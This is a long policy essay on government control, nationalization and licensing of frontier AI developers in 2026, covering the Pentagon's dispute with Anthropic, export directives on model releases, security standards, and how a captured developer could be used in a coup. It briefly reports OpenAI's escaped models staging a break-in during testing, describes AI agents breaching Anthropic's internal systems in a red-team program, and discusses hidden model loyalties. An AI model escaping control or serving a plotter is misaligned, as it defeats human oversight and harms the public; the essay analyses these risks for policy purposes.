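The Chinese government could take over a laboratory more easily than the American government could, but it has less need to. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. Beijing might take harsher measures if there were a war over Taiwan or if an indispensable company resisted guidance. Even then, the Cairo Review expects the government to tighten licensing, expand the Communist Party's presence inside companies and give them direct instructions before any formal seizure.

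A court ordered Truman to return the steel mills, but a Chinese company has no comparable court to turn to when the Communist Party leadership wants something from it.

### The arguments over public ownership

In June 2026 people with very different politics proposed giving the American public a share of the AI industry. On June 18 Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year to start, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Trump had already called a partnership with the companies "a beautiful thing." OpenAI's Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake before either spoke publicly, as Lichtenberg recounts. In July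 *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give the government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Trump told *TIME* in late September that he would not nationalize the companies but might take stakes in them.

Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a few oligarchs can't be trusted with it. He adds that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something lethal or exaggerating its power to attract investors. When some readers took this as a call for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing because the issue was sovereignty. He proposed using the Defense Production Act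 to take the companies.

The act no longer contains a power to take property, and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman had acknowledged the first problem a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He suggested waiting until the companies needed a bailout and then using the act to buy their services at almost confiscatory prices. He also wanted Congress to restore the requisition power, and hoped that a threat to add justices to the Supreme Court might persuade it to abandon the steel ruling. A democratic government might use that freedom as he intends, but abandoning the ruling would also remove an obstacle for a president who wanted an AI company for personal ends.

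In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies only if investors lose faith in them. National laboratories would continue the companies' research under congressional oversight, and public utilities would run the computers. This plan largely solves the problem of compensation, since a failing company is cheap to buy. Keeping staff would still be difficult, because researchers would be paid on civil service terms, and those who objected could leave and might be hired by a rival company.

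Opponents doubt that the public would be in charge. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer cites OECD reports that state-owned companies are prone to political interference and patronage, and fears that officials with shares in AI companies would influence their models' output. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. Mike Masnick of Techdirt saw the proposed 5 percent as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the companies, and asked who would bear the loss if the AI market fell. In *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg (2026) accused both parties of seeing quick money and ignoring the longer term. The money is also uncertain, since OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of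 $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to Lichtenberg.

Sanders's bill tries to limit political control. Seven commissioners would manage the fund, and the president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. But the fund would have half of the votes in every large AI company, enough to block any decision that needs a majority. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the bill also covers data centers and computing infrastructure, so the fund would have voting shares in the AI businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. A president who controlled four commissioners could then pressure the developers and their suppliers at the same time, however many developers there were. The risk depends heavily on whether the president could dismiss commissioners who resisted. A 5 percent stake would give the government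 far less power, unless it came with vetoes like those in the U.S. Steel deal.

### From lawful control to a coup

Truman's seizure of the steel mills was unlawful, but it wasn't a coup. He announced it publicly, informed Congress, let the companies sue and obeyed the courts. State control of an AI company becomes part of a coup when officeholders use it to escape such checks and seize power they have no right to.

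Suppose a president uses Title I to get priority access to a model for defending government networks. Congress knows about the order, and an inspector general can see how agencies use the model. So far this is lawful state control. The president's aides then secretly use the model to search the private messages of opposition candidates. This is capture, because they have evaded the limits on their access. When a judge orders them to stop, they ignore the ruling and use the model to identify and remove the officials most likely to enforce it, so that the president can stay in office after losing an election. This would be a coup, even though the company's ownership has not changed.

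A Congress full of loyalists might approve all of this, so a better test than congressional approval is whether anyone outside the president's circle can still find out what the model is doing and stop it. Expiry dates, reports to Congress and court appeals help, but secrecy weakens them. The government can classify its work with an AI company so that only a few employees know about it, and those employees risk prison if they talk. More developers would not solve this, because the president could give the secret work to whichever developer was least likely to object.

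## What happened when the US government pressed AI developers

Between February and July 2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic and then OpenAI to change how they supplied their best models. The government did not seize either company, and it took no shares, model weights or board seats. But these cases are the best recent evidence on whether having several developers limits what a government can demand from one of them.

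### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic let its military customers use Claude for work as sensitive as offensive hacking, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

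In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations, and in January he ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract.

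The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that he "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

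Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had seen what happened to a company that tried to negotiate. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

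Civilian agencies also began replacing Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to identify alternatives, and one of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The presence of other developers made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic in this case, because the Pentagon could expect to get a similar service elsewhere. It needed only one willing supplier. If each developer independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 12.5 percent with three developers and 0.1 percent with ten. The real chances are probably lower, since each company has seen what happened to the first one that refused.

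Replacing Anthropic was somewhat difficult, though. Hegseth gave his department six months to remove Claude. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Anthropic's position then improved. In April it announced Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already deploying the model. In February the government had believed it could do without Claude, but in April it wanted something that other companies might not have been able to supply. Being ahead of its rivals may therefore have protected Anthropic more than having rivals did. But a court had suspended most of the punishments in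 late March, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to Mythos.

### How the judges ruled

Michael set out the Pentagon's security reasons in a four-page memo. He called Claude a "black box" and feared that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

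Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. Lin ruled for the company on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models it had already delivered. The government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company, partly because of its statements to the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without a fair hearing.

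She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. This ban was probably the most dangerous of the measures because, taken literally, it would have covered the big cloud companies, which sell to both the military and AI developers. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it would have had much more trouble surviving without the cloud companies' computers.

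Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for criticizing the government, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Pentagon could still replace Anthropic with a company that accepted its terms.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference from Lin's ruling. Lin's case concerned a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court applied a 2018 law, which its majority read as covering "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic had no remote off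 switch, but it trained every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the May hearing, saying that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On free speech, the majority concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deliberate subversion, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

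Her warning suggests that replacing one company can also weaken the next. If OpenAI later objected to something the Pentagon wants, it would face an official who has already replaced one supplier and won in court. The court's reading of the law also applies to every contractor, so adding more developers would not weaken that reading. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA made a related complaint about increased uncertainty for contractors.

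On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

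### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second episode involved a model's public release. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, had created the voluntary 30-day review. The order also asks companies to work with the administration to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, noted that the order was a sharp change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. It expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

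Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

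The department did not explain its security concern at first. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. After two weeks of private negotiations, the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, gives this account in a letter from five Democratic senators.

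A dangerous jailbreak could be a good reason to act quickly. Mythos 5 could help find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic had kept an earlier version from the public for that reason. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic had thereby accepted the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to release like ordinary products. But it reports that the government gave the company no evidence or details, and that officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised the decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the danger justified an 18-day restriction or whether a two-day fix would have been enough.

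Having other AI developers in the market helped Anthropic's customers more than it helped Anthropic. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could switch to OpenAI or Google, although OpenAI's next model was still two weeks away from even a limited launch. These alternatives also made the shutdown easier for the government, since far more people would have complained if Anthropic had been the only source of advanced AI.

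The senators did identify one way competition might restrain officials. If American models can disappear without warning, customers may move to Chinese ones that seem cheaper and more predictable. This gives a government that wants to lead in AI a reason to keep its interventions short. The Commerce Department also can't switch off a Chinese model whose weights people have already downloaded. But there is no public evidence that worry about losing customers to Chinese models led the department to lift the controls.

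Another reason the directive had such a large effect is that Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. A company with reliable identity checks could have kept serving American citizens, although it would still have lost its foreign customers, and its foreign employees would still have lost access to the models. Identity checks are a practical defense against an export order, and a company could adopt them regardless of how many competitors it had.

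### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, the day Anthropic regained permission to serve its trusted partners. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company permission to proceed, according to the Center for American Progress.

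Officials did not need to issue an order this time. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market. We cannot know whether OpenAI complied because of that action, because it shared the government's concerns, or because a 12-day delay was not worth contesting.

Competition probably made OpenAI more eager to satisfy the government. Anthropic's models were fully available again from June 30, so OpenAI was losing potential customers to a rival for the last eight days of its wait. A company with no rivals would have lost some revenue from the delay but would still have had most of its customers in July. When companies compete closely, an official can considerably harm one of them by approving its rival first.

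The danger that worried officials was real. The senators cited the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped models as a reason for the government to stay involved. But the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so it is weaker evidence that a 12-day preview for selected customers was the right precaution.

### The charge of de facto licensing

In August the administration reportedly completed the framework for its voluntary reviews but did not publish it. Conner considered this and the two June interventions together to be *de facto licensing*, meaning government approval that companies treat as necessary although no statute requires it. The government was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could get early access and when it could be released to the public.

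The charge fits GPT-5.6 quite well, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and then waited for clearance. It fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic had already released that model and the Commerce Department used an existing legal power to restrict it, which is more like recalling a product than licensing one. A defender of the administration could add that both interventions were short, that no company was permanently refused, and that the June 2 order expressly rejected compulsory licensing. Conner himself accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

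Conner's strongest argument concerns secrecy. A normal license has published conditions, and a company that fails to get one can usually appeal. Under an unpublished framework, a president could give one political party early access to the best model before an election and withhold it from the other. He could also delay one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner did not claim that either abuse had happened, but people outside the process would have no easy way to find out if one did.

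In 2026 officials gained this kind of leverage through an export law and a request, without the licensing power that critics of licensing often assume creates it. A statute as tightly written as the July FRONTIER bill might leave officials with less discretion than they have now, provided it also restricted their use of the older powers. Conner recommended temporary restrictions of this kind, with compulsory disclosure and court review, whatever authority an administration relied on.

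### Rivals, courts and Congress

A company under pressure in 2026 could look to its rivals, the courts and Congress for help, and they gave quite different kinds.

| Possible source of protection | Pentagon dispute | June export directive | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, while some rival employees backed Anthropic in court | Customers had other models to use | Delay became more costly for OpenAI |
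| Courts | Blocked the wider ban but upheld one exclusion | Private talks ended the controls in 18 days | OpenAI complied with the request |
| Congress | Its statutes set limits, one tighter than the other | Five senators asked questions five weeks after the controls ended | The same letter asked for clear rules |

The help Anthropic got from its rivals came from their staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the court record in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They had some reason to worry that the government could press their own employers next. The courts also heard from technology trade associations, former military leaders and 149 former judges. More developers might mean more employees willing to support a rival, but their employers would still have a commercial reason to take the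 contract.

Courts gave Anthropic the most protection, though they were slow and deferred to the military. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is quick for a court, but a ruling at the same pace would have ended the June restriction only a day before the Commerce Department lifted it, and would have come too late for the GPT-5.6 preview. The appeals court took 200 days to decide its case, and in April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case was pending. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances and gave more weight to the needs of a military at war.

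Most of the protection Congress provided came from a 2010 supply-chain law, which it limited to adversaries and which required the defense secretary to consider milder measures first. Lin relied on both limits. Hegseth notified congressional committees of the designation, as the law required, but his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. The five senators who wrote in August belonged to the minority party and could only ask for answers. Their party takes control of both houses in January and will then be able to issue subpoenas.

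Whether rival developers limit a government depends on what it wants. If it wants a model for its own use, as the Pentagon did, more developers make it easier to find a willing one. If it wants to keep a capability from the public or from its opponents, every company with that capability must comply. In June officials had to deal with Anthropic and OpenAI separately. Ten such companies would have meant ten negotiations, with a good chance that at least one company would refuse or go to court.

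A president planning a coup might want a model that would help him, and might want his opponents to have nothing as good. Having many developers would make it easier for him to find such a model, but harder to keep his opponents from having one as good.

These episodes can't show what would have happened with more leading developers. If there had been ten, perhaps two or three others would have refused the same uses as Anthropic, and the Pentagon might have accepted the restrictions as normal for the industry. Or it might have found a replacement for Anthropic even sooner. The three episodes are also closer to one case than to three, because they involved the same administration and the same few companies over five months, and what OpenAI did in June may have depended on what it had seen happen to Anthropic.

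### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration and the leading companies then moved toward a joint arrangement. An industry accord followed on September 29. The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a new era. On October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The force set the December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors.

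Congress has not passed a law requiring these audits, so the accord depends on the companies' consent. If a company ignored the deadline, the Force would have to punish it through powers the government already has, such as export controls and federal contracts. No one had tested this by early December, because the deadline had not yet passed. But the June 12 directive came only ten days after Trump disclaimed compulsory licensing, so a cautious company would have good reason to treat the deadline as binding.

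A joint arrangement helps safety because a company that pays for a thorough audit does not have to worry that its rivals are saving time and money by skipping theirs. But a company also finds it harder to object to one condition when its competitors are complying and ready to take its government customers.

The balance of power will depend partly on who chooses the auditors and who reads their reports. If independent directors do, the audits mainly help a company's board check its executives. If the White House does, the president also learns which company has the most capable model and how well it is guarded.

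## Why fewer developers may be easier to secure and inspect

The December deadline for hiring outside auditors would be easier to meet if fewer companies needed them. Few people know enough about frontier models to audit one, and even fewer also know how state hackers work. Supporters of having fewer developers can therefore argue that a license should concentrate these experts at a few well-defended sites. Licensing could also shut out the careless companies that spies would otherwise target.

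Strict security also slows research, because staff can't take sensitive work home, install whatever software they like or talk freely to colleagues on other teams. Pressure from close rivals makes companies less willing to accept the delay. Forethought expects less of this pressure if all Western development happens in a single project, but doubts the difference would be large. Teams within one project can still race each other, and a government can make several companies slow down together. Rivals also have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

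### What grows with the number of companies

The AI industry's *attack surface* is every point where someone could try to break in. Part of it grows with the number of companies, because each company has its own networks, login systems and software suppliers. Closing a company removes all of them. Another part grows with the total size of the industry, regardless of which companies employ its workers, because any employee might take a bribe or open a malicious email, and every building needs guards.

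Rose Hadshar of Forethought gives the example of three laboratories with 100 staff each. A government merges them to beat China and then spends so heavily that the new project employs 1,000 people. The project has one set of systems to defend instead of three, but more than three times as many people who could leak or steal.

If each employee adds one unit of exposure and each company's systems add F units, the three laboratories have a total of 3F + 300 units and the merged project has F + 1,000. The merger therefore reduces the attack surface only if F is greater than 350, meaning that one company's systems create more exposure than 350 employees. Nobody has measured F. If the merged project had stayed at 300 people, the attack surface would have shrunk whatever F was.

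A license resembles the second case more than the first, since it doesn't come with a large amount of government money. But the companies that keep their licenses would probably take over customers and staff from those that lose them. If every employee moved, going from ten companies to three would remove seven sets of systems but leave the number of people unchanged.

Closing companies without reducing the number of researchers should protect model weights better than the know-how behind them. Developers can keep weights in a few closely guarded places, but know-how is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting weights helps guard against a coup, because a plotter needs a working model and may have no use for research methods. It helps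 less against a foreign laboratory that wants to catch up.

### Thirty inspectors

Suppose a government has 30 qualified inspectors. With three sites it can assign ten to each, but with fifteen sites it can assign only two. If inspectors work 40 hours a week, keeping one on duty for all 168 hours takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Ten inspectors could therefore keep two on duty day and night, while two inspectors would leave their site without an inspector for more than half the week.

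Comparing ten inspectors per site with two exaggerates the advantage of having three sites instead of fifteen if the three sites are larger. Suppose the industry has 15,000 employees whether it has three companies or fifteen. Each of the 30 inspectors is then responsible for 500 employees in either case. Having fewer sites saves only the time that inspectors spend learning how each company's computers, records and teams work. If that takes one inspector's full time at each company, three sites leave 27 inspectors free to investigate, and fifteen sites leave 15. The government then gets almost twice as much investigation from the same staff, not five times as much.

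### RAND's five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report.

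| Level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a bribed employee |
| 4 | The leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Developers do not say publicly which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate. The speaker said some researchers still kept model weights on their own computers, including laptops, but expected developers to move the weights into data centers over time.

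Probably no one has reached level 5. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, members of the RAND team proposed a national "sprint" to get there. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for that level, was still in its first revision in 2026. It aims for defenses that could plausibly stop opponents whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

Supporters of a single national project expect the government to give it the state's best protection. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model broke into almost all of them "not in weeks but in hours". Agencies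 can repair known flaws, but a developer that moved its weights onto a government network that spring might have been less safe than its managers believed.

### The incidents of October 2026

On October 26, Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a program that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents never reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's replies.

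Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying a supplier's. If so, 12 hours is how long it took to get into the company by its weakest route. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules and not disclosing all of its testing. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story.

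This is mildly encouraging about weights, which stayed secure against a startup for several days, but keeping them secure against a state agency for years would be far harder. It is discouraging about know-how, because RAND expects valuable research methods to be in meeting transcripts and messages about new models.

The second incident involved an insider. On September 30, OpenAI's staff found a recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room, and on October 9 the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. People used the room to discuss unreleased research, products and dealings with governments, and the engineer was not authorized to enter it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). OpenAI called the device sophisticated, although it was built around a circuit board that sells for $13.99.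 The company said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Its security team could not read the encrypted memory card, so the public does not know what the device recorded.

OpenAI also said it had evidence of plans for more devices elsewhere in the building, the Associated Press reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and is not charged with espionage. The trial starts on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

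Having fewer companies would do little to prevent an incident like this one, because the number of meeting rooms and engineers depends mainly on the size of the industry. But it might improve the response. OpenAI could afford a security team that noticed the recorder within days, and it used its own models to trace the device, whereas a small developer might have found nothing.

### Why good locks don't restrain the person in charge

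Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders who have to get past the company's security team, but a chief executive can give that team orders.

Even at level 5, a company's defenses against foreign spies would not stop a chief executive from demanding an unmonitored model to plan a seizure of power. The chief executive would not have to steal anything, because the weights could stay in the data center. The defenses would also make the plot easier to hide, since they would keep other employees, journalists and most of the board away from the computers running the model.

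Protecting weights from thieves therefore makes one way of capturing a developer harder but leaves the others open. A license could do more if its conditions applied to the company's own leaders. Companies could adopt such rules voluntarily, but the executives who approved them could also repeal them.

One condition is a complete record of how people inside the company use its strongest models, including who used which version, with which safeguards removed and for what stated purpose. The company would have to send a copy to someone outside management as it went along, so that nobody could delete entries later. An auditor can also check the record against the computers. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its records and maintenance logs account for 2.3 million. The missing chip-hours are equivalent to about 4,200 chips running all day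 on work that nobody recorded. This check would miss small uses, and a few hours of advice from a very capable model might be all a plotter needs, but a secret project to train the next model would be much harder to hide.

Under shared approval, nobody can do the most dangerous things alone. A license could require two people from different departments to agree before anyone copies weights, removes a model's safeguards, changes its training goals or turns off monitoring. This works well against a rogue engineer but badly against a chief executive who can promote or dismiss both approvers. At least one approver should therefore answer to somebody else, such as an independent board committee.

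The rules also have to cover executives explicitly. Chief executives seldom need a personal copy of the weights or the power to change security settings, and a license could forbid both. It could also require any exemption from the rules, including exemptions for secret government work, to be submitted to the board and the regulator. These rules would not last long if management could dismiss the head of security without an outside review.

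Finally, independent auditors would have to check that the company follows these rules. Questioning a model is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty, so auditors would need the training data and usage records too. They should report to the board and the regulator at the same time, because a board can lose a confrontation with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The threat of losing the license would give directors and investors a strong financial reason to take a bad report seriously.

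An executive with enough accomplices might still get around these safeguards, but the plot would need more people, any of whom might refuse or talk. AI could weaken this protection, because an executive who can give the work to an obedient model needs fewer engineers. The approvals therefore have to come from humans, and the records have to cover the actions of AI systems as well as employees.

### Bigger prizes and shared software

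Forethought warns that a single project could provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them before its security is ready. Suppose a merger raises security from level 3 to level 4 on RAND's scale, but a foreign government responds by making the theft a top priority. The merged project would then need level 5 and still be one level short. Forethought thinks centralization would make weights harder to steal but is unsure whether that would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them. It expects centralization to help more against less capable thieves than against China, which has great resources and a strong reason to want the weights.

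This objection is more serious for a merger than for a license. A merger pools computers and researchers, so it may produce a better model than any of the companies would have built alone. A license that closes seven trailing companies doesn't improve the leader's model, which every capable spy agency already wants. Some attackers who would have targeted the closed companies might still turn to the ones that remain.

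Closing some companies would do little about flaws in software that the remaining ones share. Cathedral reached Anthropic through business software that several companies used. But one repair to shared software can protect every customer. Anthropic turned the affected software off until the supplier confirmed a fix.

Licensing could make the problem worse if the regulator told every developer to use the same approved security product. Inspectors would have only one system to learn, but an attacker who found a flaw in it could use that flaw against every developer. A regulator could instead specify a result, for example that nobody can copy weights off the site without setting off an alarm, and let companies choose how to achieve it. Inspectors would then have to understand several different designs, which would use up some of the time that having fewer companies was supposed to save, but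 the extra time is probably worth it for the protections around weights.

### Strong standards for many companies

If a government can make three companies secure, it may be able to do the same for ten. Forethought suggests that the government could provide security itself or require it by law, and that companies would pay for it because so much money is at stake. Research could also make strong security cheaper. Work on the level 5 standard, for example, helps every developer once it is done.

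Suppose designing a level 5 data center costs $2 billion and installing the design costs each company another $500 million. Three companies would spend $3.5 billion in total, or about $1.2 billion each. Ten companies would spend $7 billion in total, but only $700 million each, because more of them would share the design cost. Having fewer companies therefore lowers the industry's total spending but raises each company's share.

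Security requires expertise as well as money. If there are ten companies, all ten security teams must follow the rules every day, because a thief needs only one lapse. There may not yet be enough experts to staff a seventh or tenth team. This is the best remaining argument for having few developers, but it will weaken as more people train for the work.

A bill of $700 million might also drive out some developers even if the regulator refuses no one a license. Someone who wants secure developers could accept that loss without wanting a small industry for its own sake. A regulator who sets the standard first will keep every company that can meet it, but setting the number of developers first might exclude some of those companies.

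### When the government is the captor

All of this assumes that the inspectors want to prevent capture. A president who wants to take control of the developers could appoint loyal people to run the inspection agency. The agency could then learn from the usage records which company has the most useful model and which employees have objected to orders. Its inspectors would already have passes to the buildings, and it could threaten to suspend the license of any company that resists. With three companies to watch, it would have ten inspectors for each.

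Rules that restrain a company executive don't automatically restrain a government official. Requiring two approvals offers little protection if the second comes from the president's appointee, and a president can label an investigation secret as easily as an executive can. RAND's security levels don't help either, because they measure resistance to people who break in, and a government inspector has authorized access.

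The argument for fewer developers depends on courts and a legislature that can still restrain the president. Sending copies of the records to a court or congressional committee would make the records harder to misuse, but only if the recipients are willing to act against the president.

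## Whether rival developers could stop a captured one

Suppose a chief executive or a president has taken control of an AI company and has begun using its best model to seize power. Critics of licensing hope that the company's competitors would get in the way. A competitor could do so only if it meets four conditions:

1. It notices what has happened.
2. It has comparable models and enough computers to run them.
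3. It does not depend on the captor.
4. It has a lawful way to act.

The number of developers in a country is a poor guide to any of these. Suppose there are ten and someone captures the best one. Five of the other nine have models that are a year behind. Two more rent their computers from the captured company, and another gets most of its revenue from the officials behind the plot. The last one may not have noticed the capture. A country with only three developers could easily have two rivals better placed to stop a captured one.

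Competitors have the expertise and motive to look for each other's faults. But they can test only released models, and a plotter would probably use an unreleased one. When Forethought published its coup report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A rival might still see indirect signs, such as unusually large chip orders or several senior researchers leaving at once, though both usually have innocent explanations.

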